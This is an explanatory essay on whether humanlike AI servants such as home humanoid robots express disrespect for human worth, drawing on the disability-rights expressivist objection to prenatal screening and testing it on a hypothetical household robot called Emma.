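# Humanlike AI Servants and Attitudes Toward Human Worth

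## What humanlike AI servants are and what is said against them

A humanlike AI servant is an AI system built to obey, with a human appearance, voice or emotional manner. Someone owns or rents it, and its owner or maker can replace it at will. Voice assistants come close to this description, as do many companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner in a chat window. Humanoid home robots fit it most fully. Several companies now advertise them, but almost nobody lives with one yet.

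*Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) lists many objections to these machines, including that they deceive their users, may crowd out human company, and may leave lonely people lonelier. A different objection, about human worth, is that building a machine in the image of a person, ordering it about and then throwing it away expresses a low opinion of people or teaches them to value one another less. Either charge could be true even if the machine works perfectly and makes its owner happy.

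The worry is older than the technology. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined tools that worked on command, such as shuttles that wove by themselves, and remarked that masters would then have no need of slaves. His society regarded slaves as living tools, as *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021), an article on the ethics of social robots, notes, so a self-moving tool was simply a substitute for a slave. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots*, written in 1920 and first performed in January 1921, the substitutes are themselves slaves, artificial people who work in a factory and who by the end of the play want their freedom and a way to have children. Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labor or drudgery. The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, finds the same mixture of fantasy and guilt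 in nearly all later robot fiction, with audiences wanting the servant and feeling bad about wanting it. But the robots in this fiction usually have minds, and it is less obvious what there is to feel guilty about if they don't.

### Humanlike, servant and disposable

The definition has three parts, and they come apart in actual products.

An AI servant is *humanlike* if it looks, sounds or expresses emotion like a human. Nyholm et al. define a humanoid robot as one designed to look and behave like a human being. Such robots range from the stylized Pepper to Erica, an extremely realistic robot modeled on an imaginary woman. Chatbots have no body, but people respond to them as if they were human because they talk. This is an example of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things, which also leads people to see faces in random patterns and social dramas in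 the movements of geometric shapes. Roboticists deliberately use this tendency when they design machines that display happiness or anger, an outgoing or shy personality, or a gender.

A *servant* is a system that someone owns or rents and that its makers built to obey. It is *disposable* if its owner or maker can reset, delete, replace or scrap it whenever they choose, with no duty to the servant itself.

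A Roomba vacuum cleaner is a servant, but Nyholm and colleagues describe it as looking more like a hockey puck or a beetle than a person. Mindar, a robot that recites the Heart Sutra in a Japanese temple, is humanlike but hardly a servant, since worshippers come to listen to it, not to give it orders. Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch, is neither humanlike nor much use for housework, but its owner can still scrap it. The person who commands a robot may also not be the one who decides when to scrap it. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), a customer who leases Spot, a four-legged robot, gets only the right to use it, while the company remains its sole owner. So an objection to commanding a robot may not apply to scrapping it, or vice versa.

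Disposability is the hardest of the three to remove. Every robot and chatbot on sale is disposable because the law treats them all as property. Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia an honorary citizen, but Sophia is still a product of Hanson Robotics. Some products are harder to replace in practice. A user wouldn't happily exchange a companion app that has stored years of their conversations for a fresh copy, but the user's attachment doesn't put the company under any duty to the app.

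### Home humanoids in late 2026

NEO, a robot from 1X, a California-based company founded in Norway, has all three features. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised a "personal housekeeper" that folds laundry, organizes shelves and fetches things on a spoken command, converses through a built-in language model, and draws on a memory of earlier conversations. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. It stands five foot six, weighs 66 pounds and wears a knitted suit. The product page, 1X's *NEO*, also lists "Emotive Ear Rings", which indicate such things as battery level and attention.

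The company's designers thought hard about how human to make the robot. They told Eberhardt, in *Inside the company building America's first mail-order servant robot*, that broad shoulders made the body threatening and a tapered abdomen made it "a little too sexy", so they settled on a genderless and slightly cartoonish figure. Madeline Gannon, a designer who works on how people and robots interact, had other reservations. She told Eberhardt that people want clean dishes, not a robot that does them, and that the chores these machines take over are mostly ones that women or immigrants do now.

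NEO cannot yet do much of this unaided. When Eberhardt visited the company, a human operator wearing a virtual-reality headset still had to control the robot remotely for most tasks. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reported in February that it still needed help. In July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) described impressive hands, with a sense of touch and control over their grip, but said the robot still lacked reliable autonomy. 1X has built the capacity to make 10,000 of the robots in the first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Yet Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), a trade guide updated on November 30, found no confirmed delivery to a customer. The Chinese company Unitree already sells humanoids online, from $4,900. Among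 American makers, Figure AI supplies only business partners, and Tesla aims to deliver its Optimus robot to outsiders around the end of 2027. The guide cites an analyst firm's estimate that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, but most went to factories, laboratories and schools.

Almost nobody has lived with a humanoid servant yet, so evidence about the effects on a household has to come from laboratory studies or from the voice assistants and chatbots people already use. These are imperfect stand-ins. Nyholm and colleagues observe that assistants such as Alexa and Siri often make it obvious that they are artificial, which a robot that has a face and remembers birthdays may not.

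### Dignity and price

Human worth is the value that people have equally and regardless of their usefulness, so that nobody can swap one person for another like a tool. The classic account is in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which divides things into those with a price and those with a dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as a hammer can be replaced by another hammer or the money to buy one, while a thing with dignity is above price and has no equivalent. Kant thought that skill and diligence at work have a price, as do wit and liveliness, but that persons have dignity because they are capable of morality. This reason is hard to apply to infants and to people with severe cognitive disabilities, but someone who thinks all human beings have equal worth can accept the distinction between price and dignity without basing dignity on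 the capacity for morality.

A humanlike servant is odd because it has the features by which people recognize someone with dignity, yet it also has a price. A hired housekeeper sells work but remains a person, and a person has no price. If the agency sends somebody else, it has replaced a worker in a role, and nobody thinks one human being has been traded for another. A customer who buys a humanoid gets the work, the face, the friendly voice and the appearance of goodwill together, and can exchange them all for a newer model.

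The fact that humanlike AI servants look human and are sold does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Shop mannequins also look human and are sold, and few people find them degrading to humanity. If the servants are different, it must be because of their obedience, their responsiveness, or the combination of the two.

### Three questions

Talk of "robot slavery" tends to combine several complaints. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, whom *The Virtuous Servant Owner* quotes at length, say the basic problem of social robotics is that companies design robots to resemble humans and also to belong to them and obey them. They argue that robots will be "perceived more and more as slave-like" as they become more autonomous, and that using an intelligent, autonomous agent as an instrument one owns is the very definition of slavery. That definition seems too broad. A sheepdog is intelligent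 and makes its own decisions, and a shepherd owns it and uses it to move sheep, but most people would not call the dog a slave. Surely slavery is wrong because the slave is a person. It helps to separate three questions.

An AI servant has moral status if it can itself be wronged. A cat has some moral status, but a rock has none, so kicking a rock does not wrong it. Petersen reserves "person" for beings with full ethical standing like our own, whatever they are made of, so E.T. would be a person without being human. Whether any present AI system has moral status is disputed. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a sentient person, but some commentators thought his published transcripts showed only how easily such systems confuse people.

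**Does making or using it express something about people?** This is a question about meaning. A crowd can express hostility toward someone by burning an effigy, though the effigy feels nothing. A humanlike servant could likewise convey contempt for women, domestic workers, or people in general, even if it has no inner experience.

**Does it change how people regard one another?** This is a question about cause and effect. Even if an AI servant has no feelings, using one could change how people regard each other, just as a violent film could make its viewers rougher. Finding out requires studying the people who use it.

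The second and third questions therefore arise even if the machine feels nothing. They persist because the user knows that the robot is a machine but experiences it as something more, a mismatch that the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls the gap problem. *The Virtuous Servant Owner* leaves conscious robots aside as a distant prospect and deals only with "mindless humanoids", but it still finds a moral problem in how people treat them.

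Answering one of these two questions doesn't settle the other. A man who abuses a humanoid alone in his apartment may express contempt for women and still treat the women he meets as he did before. A child who learns to bark orders at a speaker may start using the same tone with the babysitter, even though nobody in the house ever expressed anything about babysitters. Experiments bear directly on the child's case but much less on the man's, where the dispute is about how to interpret what he does.

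The main positions differ largely over which question matters:

- Instrumentalists hold that a robot is a tool however it looks, and Joanna Bryson, the best known of them, thinks robots should be servants that people own.
- Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel answer that moral standing depends on how a thing appears to people and how they relate to it, since nobody can look inside another being to check for consciousness.
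- Anne Gerdes and other writers on virtue extend Kant's view of animals to robots: people have no duties to the machine, but they have duties regarding it, for the sake of their own character and of other people.
- Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio are among those who dispute that analogy with animals.
- Some philosophers expect robots eventually to have ethical significance like ours, and conclude that giving them menial work would then be a new form of slavery.
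- Petersen agrees about the significance and rejects the conclusion, because an artificial person could be designed to want the work.
- Expressivist critics, who take their argument from the disability-rights movement, object to the attitude toward people that a practice expresses, whether or not it harms the thing used.

### A household humanoid

An imaginary example can help test all of these. Suppose a family leases a humanoid robot to cook and clean. It runs entirely on its own software and feels nothing. It has a woman's voice, and the company markets it as Emma. When someone in the family insults it, it thanks them pleasantly and goes on with the dishes. When the lease ends, the company collects and scraps it, and the family can have a new Emma the same afternoon.

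Much of this is close to what companies already offer. NEO's subscribers commit to six months and then extend the plan or return the robot, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. The woman's voice departs from NEO's genderless design, and the thanks and the scrapping are stipulations. The example also stipulates that software controls Emma, because a remote operator can steer NEO. If a person were steering Emma, an insult in the laundry room might reach that person at work, and the first question would have an easy answer.

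We can also change one detail at a time to see what an objection depends on. Emma could have a flat synthetic voice and a model number. It could stay silent when insulted, or the company could refurbish it for another family. If an objection no longer applies once the woman's voice is gone, it was probably about the treatment of women, and a critic who wants to condemn humanlike servants in general will need a different objection.

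## How an action can express disrespect: the debate over prenatal screening

The expressivist argument, which a critic of Emma might borrow, began as an objection to prenatal testing. Doctors can test a fetus for conditions such as Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis, and many women who learn of such a condition end the pregnancy. Fertility clinics can also test embryos and implant only the unaffected ones. In the 1990s, disability advocates argued that these choices, and the medical services that made them routine, expressed a low opinion of living disabled people.

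### How the complaint became an argument

Laura Hershey made an early version of the complaint in *Ms.* magazine in 1994. In 1996, the feminist philosopher Susan Wendell wrote that widespread selective abortion sends disabled people the message "we do not want any more like you", a line quoted in *Hostile environments?*, an article on Down's syndrome in contemporary culture. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thought the complaint mistaken, coined the term "expressivist objection" the same year, according to *Expressivist objections to prenatal screening and testing* (Boardman and Thomas, 2022).

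Adrienne Asch, the bioethicist who defended the complaint most persistently, was never comfortable with its name. In 2000, after a project at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, she and Erik Parens published a broader "disability rights critique" of prenatal testing. They argued that discrimination causes most of the hardship of being disabled, so prenatal diagnosis addresses the wrong problem. They also thought that parents who turn away an otherwise wanted child because of a disability are often wrong about what raising the child would be like.

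Asch supported women's freedom to end a pregnancy for any reason, and in *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing* (2003) she denied that outsiders should read parents' decisions as messages. She criticized the professionals instead, citing a study by Abby Lippman and Benjamin Wilfond of what genetic counselors told families about Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. Parents already raising an affected child heard about education, play and relationships, while expectant parents heard mostly about medical complications. Asch took the counselors to mean that a disabled child was a misfortune to avoid if possible.

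*Expressed Ableism* (Campbell and Stramondo, 2023) opens with the story of Rebecca Cokley, a disability-rights advocate with achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism. While she was giving birth to her second child by cesarean, the anesthesiologist suggested that her obstetrician tie her tubes as well. Cokley, her husband and the obstetrician all refused at once, so it was never likely to happen. But she had heard one doctor tell another that she shouldn't have more children. It is reasonable to think that the anesthesiologist expressed a disrespectful judgment, even though nobody can say exactly which one. Perhaps he thought that people with dwarfism make poor parents, or that they shouldn't be born.

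Campbell and Stramondo put the standard argument roughly like this:

1. Choosing against disability expresses something negative or disrespectful about disabled people.
2. There is a moral reason not to express such things.
3. So there is a moral reason not to choose against disability.

Some advocates take the message to be that disabled lives are not worth living, others that disabled people are too great a burden. As Cokley's case suggests, the argument can hold despite this disagreement, provided the message is disrespectful on any plausible account of it. "Choosing against disability" also covers more than abortion. It includes parents having a surgeon correct their child's condition, and a person preferring to die rather than live with a disability.

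Buchanan's reply depended on a strict test. He held that a decision expresses a judgment only if nobody could be moved to make it, or could rationally make it, without accepting the judgment. Prospective parents may instead fear for their marriage or want their child to have more opportunities, so by this test their decision expresses no judgment about the worth of disabled people.

If an action expressed an attitude only when nobody could do it without holding that attitude, hardly any action would express anything. Jayaram (2022) points out in *Expecting Equality* that somebody could always have done the same thing ironically or out of misguided kindness. A man who urges gay people to undergo conversion therapy may sincerely want to spare them discrimination, but he is still telling them that they are unacceptable as they are.

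### Message, evidence and social meaning

The word "express" is ambiguous, and Campbell and Stramondo try the argument on three readings of it.

People sometimes express contempt deliberately. Campbell and Stramondo agree that it would be wrong to choose against disability in order to insult disabled people, but they think hardly any parents do this. Parents are thinking about how the decision will change their family's life, and anyone who wants to insult disabled people has quicker ways to do it. Deliberate messages may be more common in the opposite choice. Campbell and Stramondo have heard of a disability scholar who took her siblings' refusal of prenatal testing as an affirmation of her own value.

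*Disability, Offense, and the Expressivist Objection to Medical Aid in Dying* responds that an act can carry a message even if nobody meant to send one. That seems right, but it does not explain where the unintended message comes from.

On the evidential reading, choosing against disability expresses disrespect because it is evidence that the parents have *ableist* attitudes, meaning attitudes that disrespect disabled people for their disabilities in a society that already treats them unjustly. The usual objection is that many parents have no such attitudes and may instead worry about money or about who will look after the child when they die. Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, replies that possible innocent motives don't excuse actual bad ones. If a man misses his uncle's birthday party because he can't stand the uncle, it hardly matters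 that he could have been held up at work. Innocent-sounding motives can also rest on prejudice, such as the assumption that a disabled child brings its parents only trouble.

So one could limit the argument to parents whose choice does reveal an ugly attitude, such as a couple who fear that a child with Down syndrome would make it harder to fit in at the country club. Campbell and Stramondo accept this but object that the argument now gives the couple a reason not to reveal their attitudes, when surely the problem is that they have them. An open bigot does harm that a secret one doesn't, by hurting people and winning others over. But exposure can also be useful, since it warns disabled people whom to avoid and sometimes makes the bigot reconsider.

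The unintended message might instead come from the action's *social meaning*, which is what it conveys in a given society, whatever the person doing it intends. Raising a middle finger and burning the flag both have social meanings in the United States. In the sense Campbell and Stramondo consider, the meaning belongs to the action itself, so stomping on a religious text could be disrespectful even if no one saw it. If choosing against disability had a disrespectful social meaning, the choice would be disrespectful even when the motives were innocent.

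An action expresses disrespect *directly* if people conventionally use it for that purpose, as they use slurs. It does so *indirectly* if people widely associate it with other disrespectful things. A white entertainer who darkens his skin to impersonate a Black celebrity may mean no harm, but his act still expresses disrespect because white performers have a long history of mocking Black Americans this way.

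Nobody uses abortion as a conventional insult, so any disrespect in it would have to be indirect. The most likely source is its association with eugenics. American eugenicists had disabled people confined to institutions and sterilized by force, and the writer Eli Clare traces both those programs and present-day selection to ableist attitudes. Campbell and Stramondo doubt that the association is strong enough to make abortion disrespectful. Most people know little about this history, and the old programs were coercive, whereas parents now decide for themselves.

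They also consider whether prenatal screening expresses disrespect through its association with the way society treats disabled people today, and they offer a clever test. If someone makes an obscene gesture, learning that he meant nothing by it doesn't entirely settle whether it was disrespectful. Yet many scholars have answered the expressivist argument by saying that parents often mean no disrespect, as if that did settle the question. This suggests that screening, unlike the gesture, has no established disrespectful meaning.

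But the test depends on whose reactions count, and many disabled people are not satisfied by that answer. Jayaram asks how a reasonable person who knew the history would see the motive behind an act. Such a person would listen closely to the people it affects. Someone with Down syndrome sees many other people's decisions about the condition over a lifetime, while a prospective parent may make only one. Their view isn't final, because people who have faced a lot of discrimination may also see it where there is none.

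Even a settled social meaning might not give anyone a reason to avoid an act. Campbell and Stramondo imagine a woman who burns her furniture to keep warm during a city-wide winter blackout, then her papers, clothes and, with regret, all her books, including a Bible and a Quran. She feels no contempt, and nobody suffers from what she does. Even if burning scripture has a disrespectful meaning, Campbell and Stramondo find it unclear that she has any moral reason not to do it. They suspect that when disrespectful acts are wrong, it is because of their motives or consequences.

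The case is not decisive. If the woman had to burn either the Quran or a phone book, many people would think she should burn the phone book. That suggests she has some reason to spare the Quran, though a weak one that her need for warmth easily outweighs. Or perhaps the emergency changes what the burning means. But without contempt or harm, not much of the objection seems to remain.

### Parents and programs

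Campbell and Stramondo discuss individual choices, not laws or policies. The complaint that screening expresses disrespect may be justified against a national program even if it isn't justified against a couple, and this difference explains some of the dispute between Tom Shakespeare and Søren Holm.

Shakespeare, a disability scholar, argued in *Disability Rights and Wrongs* (2006) that we shouldn't interpret a decision to have a prenatal test or an abortion as disrespect. People can try to prevent the birth of impaired children and also support the rights of disabled people who are already here. Holm, in *The expressivist objection to prenatal diagnosis* (2008), granted that these are compatible, and compared them to the positions of a politician who says he wants to keep asylum seekers out but supports the refugees already in the country. These positions are also consistent, but listeners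 would still wonder what he thinks of refugees.

Holm argued that screening expresses contempt if legislators often fund it, doctors often recommend it or parents often use it because they think poorly of disabled people. The contempt doesn't have to follow logically from screening itself. He thought screening could be free of contempt in a country that met disabled people's reasonable needs, gave unbiased counseling and took no account of the money saved when fewer disabled children were born. He didn't think existing programs were like that, and Shakespeare himself had criticized the language used about them.

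An institution's reasons are easier to find out than a couple's, because institutions publish theirs. Parens and Asch observed that cost-cutting health systems in the United States often encouraged genetic testing on the grounds that fewer children with expensive needs would be born. Even so, Jamie Lindemann Nelson, another philosopher, thinks the message of public support for testing is much less clear than the one the Confederate flag over South Carolina's statehouse plainly sent to Black citizens. Asch agreed with Nelson about parents but not about the testing programs.

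Jayaram argues that when a couple decide they can't afford to raise a disabled child, their attention to cost itself expresses disrespect, even though they make no judgment about whether the child's life would be worth living. Jayaram compares this to families in India who have aborted female fetuses partly because daughters need dowries and earn less than sons. The financial motive doesn't make that practice harmless, because it still expresses the view that nobody has to bear the higher cost of a girl when a boy is available. The same view keeps girls out of school. Disabled people likewise depend on employers who will pay to accommodate them when a cheaper candidate is available. In the American figures Jayaram cites, only 33 percent of working-age disabled people had jobs, compared with 77 percent of others.

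Jayaram hesitates to blame individual parents, who may be deciding only which future child to have and may have no money to spare. He thinks a government expresses disrespect more clearly when it allows selection against conditions such as Down syndrome but could have covered families' extra costs instead. It seems doubtful that permission alone expresses this much disrespect. A government may simply want to leave decisions about pregnancy to pregnant women, as Asch did. Jayaram answers that parents have no general right to information about a future child, but someone can agree with him and still be wary of a state that withholds it. Paying for screening and promoting it are stronger evidence of what a government thinks.

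### One trait for the whole person

Buchanan also argued that one can devalue a disability without devaluing the people who have it. On his view, we want less disability because we care about everyone's welfare and opportunities, including those of disabled people. Similarly, we don't think oncologists insult cancer patients by trying to get rid of cancer.

The comparison fails because cancer treatment aims to save the patient, while selection against a congenital condition prevents the birth of the person who would have had it. Some disabled people also regard their condition as part of who they are. Many Deaf people see deafness as a cultural identity with its own language. On Martha's Vineyard in the late nineteenth century, one baby in 155 was born deaf, and so many hearing residents could sign that deafness was no barrier to conversation. But the argument from identity applies only to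 some conditions, and Buchanan and his coauthors remarked that it is not plausible to speak of a Tay-Sachs culture.

Asch and the philosopher David Wasserman made a different complaint, that selection lets one trait stand for the whole person. They called this synecdoche, after the figure of speech. In their view, parents who wanted a child learn one fact about it and then disregard everything else it might have been. A 1999 Hastings Center report, quoted in *Is selecting better than modifying?*, gave the message as "there's no need to find out about the rest". Asch compared this to a professor dismissing a student because of how she looks, before hearing what she might contribute to the class.

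Lucas, whom Boardman and Thomas interviewed, knew this from experience. He was 27 and had spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles. He said people describe him as "that guy in the wheelchair", never by his dark hair or brown eyes. He thought selective abortion for his condition followed the same principle.

Critics have replied that Asch's objection is weak whether or not a disability is part of someone's identity. If it is, judging the person by it seems less unfair, and if it isn't, rejecting the disability doesn't reject the person. Jayaram answers that a trait can be part of an identity without being the most important part, which seems right. A more serious difficulty is that parents rarely consider the trait alone. They also think about time, money and their other children. So the objection fits parents who hear the words "Down syndrome" and ask nothing further,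 but it hardly applies to those who have found out what the child's life and their own would probably be like.

### Expressive harms and ableist motives

Campbell and Stramondo prefer to argue from consequences and motives directly, which avoids having to settle what an act expresses.

An *expressive harm* is a bad effect on people that occurs because someone perceives an action as disrespectful to them. Disabled people who see a choice this way may take offense, think less of themselves or withdraw from public life, and other people may feel confirmed in their prejudices. According to the *expressive harms argument*, people have a moral reason to avoid a choice against disability when it is likely to do such damage. Campbell and Stramondo cite research that links stigma to poor health, loneliness and avoidance of medical care. But that research concerns stigma in general and doesn't show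 how much of the damage comes from prenatal selection.

The perception doesn't have to be accurate. One English word for "miserly" sounds like a racial slur but has no connection with it, and Campbell and Stramondo think speakers have a reason to avoid the word because a misunderstanding can hurt too. They answer the objection that it is unfair for other people's mistakes to restrict what one does by saying that this reason is only one among others, and perhaps a weaker one when the perception is unreasonable.

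A harder problem is that one act makes little difference. They cite an estimate that about 85 percent of prospective parents in the United States who receive a diagnosis of Down syndrome choose abortion. People with Down syndrome may find that figure painful, but no single couple noticeably affects it. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, and it also comes up with pollution and factory farming.

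Campbell and Stramondo sketch several answers without choosing among them. One is to accept that a negligible contribution gives no reason to refrain. Another is that a single act sometimes matters a great deal to somebody. Deborah Kent, a writer blind since birth, remembered her husband's delight when he discovered that their baby could see. He rushed to phone her parents, and she listened to the celebrations in silence, a memory that still hurt years later. An act could also have a small chance of a large effect, if news of it spread widely. Or it may be wrong to take part in a collective harm, however small one's share.

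Kent's story shows that a single act can hurt, but the people who hurt her were her husband and parents. Strangers with a condition seldom hear about a particular couple's abortion, and if nobody hears about it, it can't cause expressive harm. The argument is therefore much weaker against a private decision than against a public program.

The *ableist motivation argument* applies even to decisions that nobody hears about. Ableist attitudes disrespect an oppressed group, and there is a moral reason not to act from such attitudes. Parents therefore have a moral reason not to choose against disability when their motive would be ableist, even if they don't recognize it in themselves. The one-trait complaint is a special case of this argument, since reducing people to a disability is one kind of ableist attitude.

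Acting on a disrespectful attitude seems to add to the fault of having it, even when nobody suffers. Campbell and Stramondo describe strangers who photograph people with dwarfism and pass the pictures around for a laugh. Surely the strangers wrong the people in the pictures, including those who never find out. Acting on an attitude also usually means failing to distance oneself from it, which is one reason adultery seems worse than wanting to commit it.

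Sometimes only one of these arguments applies. In a society free of prejudice, people could still mistake an innocent choice for a contemptuous one, which would then cause harm without an ableist motive. Someone who hides their prejudice against disabled people might have an abortion from that motive without causing harm. If parents have decent motives and their choice has no such effects, neither argument counts against them. Even where one does apply, the family's circumstances may outweigh it.

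### Why an expressed judgment could wrong someone

A further question is whether expressing a low opinion of people wrongs them in itself. Timothy Murphy, a critic of the expressivist objection, thinks parents' use of prenatal tests does no harm that would justify restricting it, because disabled people remain as free as before to study, travel and form relationships. Magnusson replies that we can wrong people without harming them materially. He thinks the wrong is more than offense, which seems too mild a word for what people feel when they regard screening as a eugenic project. He also doesn't think the one-trait complaint explains the wrong. If rejecting a fetus for one trait discriminates against anyone, it would seem to be the child who might have been born, and the question is about disabled people who already exist.

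Magnusson's own account comes from *relational egalitarianism*, the view that equality depends on whether people have the same status and can deal with one another as equals, as well as on how much each person has. A state committed to this must treat all its citizens with equal concern and respect, and must be seen to do so. The legal theorists Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes concluded that what laws express matters as well as what they do. For example, a law that segregates public washrooms by race treats Black citizens as a kind of contamination, which is incompatible with their being equal members of the community. This is true even if the washrooms are equally good and the legislators feel no malice and only want to please white voters.

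This looks like a counterexample to the idea that only motives and consequences matter. It is an imperfect one, because legislators who pander to racist voters are putting those voters' contempt into law, and it is hard to believe that such a law would do no damage. Magnusson himself expects it to undermine people's self-respect. But Black citizens could complain without proving any damage, by pointing out that their own government had publicly ranked them below their neighbors.

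Magnusson applies this to an imaginary public program that screens for achondroplasia. People with dwarfism can live well, many take pride in their community, and much of their disadvantage comes from stigma and poor accommodation. A government can't easily claim that it is preventing their births for the sake of their welfare, so people with dwarfism could fairly conclude that it thinks society would be better without them. But Tay-Sachs disease causes a child great suffering and an early death, so the government has a good reason to offer tests for it, and the interests of parents can outweigh the complaint. The account gives disabled people a claim against their state, but it is less clear what claim it gives them against a couple, who have no power to assign anyone a rank in society.

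### What disabled people and their families said

Boardman and Thomas combined two sets of British interviews from 2017 to 2019. Thomas had interviewed 22 parents of children with Down syndrome, and Boardman had interviewed 62 people about inherited conditions such as cystic fibrosis, hemophilia and the blood disorder thalassemia. Most of Boardman's participants had such a condition themselves, but 16 were relatives of people with fragile X syndrome, which causes intellectual disability. Neither researcher had planned to ask about the expressivist objection, but participants kept raising it.

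Harriet, who was 21 and had type II spinal muscular atrophy, said that nothing tells a person "you were a mistake, you shouldn't be here!" more than a screening program does. Aman, who had thalassemia and spent many days a month sick in bed, thought that people should be forced to stop passing it on. Antonia described her own type II muscular atrophy as "just a different way of being a person in the world", but she could understand why parents would want to avoid type I, which usually killed children before their second birthday.

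How people responded to screening depended largely on whether they saw their condition as part of themselves. Those with a stable condition that began early in life tended to see it that way, and they took screening as a comment on their own lives. Those whose condition began later or made them ill were more likely to see it as a disease they would gladly be without.

Stigma also seemed to weaken objections to screening. Nyasia hid her thalassemia because it could bring shame on her family and make it harder for her and her brothers to marry, and she favored screening it out. Parents of children with Down syndrome mostly said the public was friendly, and this seemed to strengthen their objections to screening. So how much a group protests may be a poor guide to how badly other people treat it.

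Participants who disliked the message often still wanted the technology to be available. *Attitudes toward population screening among people living with fragile X syndrome* (Boardman, 2020) had found a similar ambivalence among 19 people who had a fragile X condition or a relative with one. The great majority wanted screening before conception and after birth, but only five supported it during pregnancy. One participant said of a family member, "I wouldn't wish him away, I'd just wish his fragile X syndrome away". Screening before conception can also reduce the number of children born with fragile X, so these families evidently didn't see every attempt to prevent the condition as an insult.

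We can't tell from the interviews how common any of these views is. Boardman recruited 50 of the 62 participants through charities and patient registries, and Thomas spoke to parents, not to their children with Down syndrome. Other researchers have asked people with Down syndrome, and *Ethics in genetic counselling* cites their finding that screening can add to the sadness of people who already feel devalued. Shakespeare's view, which the same article adopts, is that this doesn't give them a veto over screening policy. It is still a reason for the people who run the programs to take great care over what they tell prospective parents about Down syndrome.

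## Whether building humanlike servants sends a message about people

A critic of humanlike servants can borrow the argument against prenatal screening by changing its subject. Campbell and Stramondo's version then becomes:

1. Making or using a humanlike AI servant expresses something disrespectful about people, or about some group of them.
2. There is a moral reason not to express such things.
3. So there is a moral reason not to make or use humanlike AI servants.

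The argument usually supplements other objections, but here it has to stand on its own. If a man treats a woman as his inferior, that is already objectionable, and Jonker (2026), in *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets*, doubts that we learn anything more by adding that it "means" she is inferior. But Emma, the household robot from the earlier example, feels nothing, so insulting it mistreats nobody. If the insult is still disrespectful to people, it must be because of what it expresses.

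### Emma on each reading

The family leased Emma because they wanted clean dishes, and the company wanted customers. Neither meant to insult anyone. There could be exceptions. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) describes an ex-partner who builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. He may mean it as an insult, but that is an objection to him, not to household robots.

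A lease is also weak evidence of what people think of one another. How someone treats the robot may reveal more. Sparrow describes a man with two robot butlers, who speaks politely to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people would think this both racist and wrong. The man's politeness to the white robot rules out the innocent explanation that he is rude to all machines. If Emma's family had a second robot with a man's voice and insulted only Emma, we could draw a similar conclusion about them.

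Even so, this wouldn't show that leasing Emma was wrong. Jonker makes the same point about paying for sex. If many of the buyers are misogynists, that is an objection to those buyers. Someone who objects to the market itself has to show that even a buyer without misogynistic attitudes is doing something misogynistic.

The company is easier to criticize, because its employees chose the name and the voice and wrote the line of thanks. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, argues that designing a robot expresses an attitude much more than using one does, because design takes money, time and a team's cooperation. He was writing about robots built to cater to rape fantasies, and the purpose of those robots is clear. Emma's designers may just have tested several voices and kept the one customers liked. But if customers liked it because they expect a woman to do the housework, the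 company has built their prejudice into its product.

Finally, Emma might have a disrespectful social meaning. Leasing a robot is not a conventional insult, so any disrespect would have to come from Emma's association with the people who used to do such work, or still do it, for little or no pay. Campbell and Stramondo's test is whether an innocent motive settles the matter. "We only wanted clean dishes" seems a good answer to someone who finds the lease disrespectful, but a poor one to someone who has just heard Emma thank a teenager for calling it a stupid cow. That person would still want to know why anybody made Emma respond that way.

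### Changing the voice, the thanks and the scrapping

The significance of a robot servant's voice depends on who has done that kind of work before. If the company gave Emma a flat synthetic voice and a model number, any message about women would largely disappear, even though the robot would do the same work and obey the same orders. If the company instead called the robot James and gave it a man's voice, it would not be equally insulting to men, because hardly anyone thinks housework is what men are for. James would sound like a butler, and if the robot offended anyone, it would probably be because of class.

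Emma's thanks for abuse are worse than its voice. According to Jonker, thanking commits a speaker to having a certain attitude, so we can criticize a person who says "thank you" without gratitude. Nobody can hold Emma to such a commitment, so its thanks are more like an actor's line. Jonker says that a stage kiss expresses affection even though the actors feel none, and Emma's line depicts gratitude for abuse in the same way. A playwright might write such a scene to condemn the abuser, but the company wrote it to keep the abuser comfortable. The thanks don't help Emma do the dishes. The company may have a commercial reason not to have a robot scold its customers, but silence would serve that purpose equally well.

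Scrapping is harder to interpret. If the critic objects to destroying something that looks like a person, the company could answer by refurbishing Emma for another family. If the objection is that a new Emma with the same face and name arrives the same afternoon, refurbishing the old one doesn't address it. This second objection is closer to the idea of human worth, which implies that one person can't replace another. But parents also replace a lost doll with an identical one, and nobody takes this as a comment on children. It would be different if Emma begged to stay as the van pulled up, because the company would then be staging the disposal of an unwilling person. Without such a performance, scrapping a robot seems to express very little.

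### Whom the message would insult

A prenatal screening program targets a condition that living people have, and someone with Down syndrome can see that if it succeeds, there will be fewer people like them. The makers of Emma do not select against anyone, and leasing a robot does not prevent a child from being born, so it is less clear who is entitled to feel insulted.

Disrespect usually places some people below others, as the law segregating washrooms did. Because Emma has a human form, the robot might be said to send a disrespectful message about everyone, but such a message ranks nobody and applies equally to whoever sends it. A misanthrope can insult the whole human race, but it is hard to see why a person who leases a dishwashing robot would be doing so.

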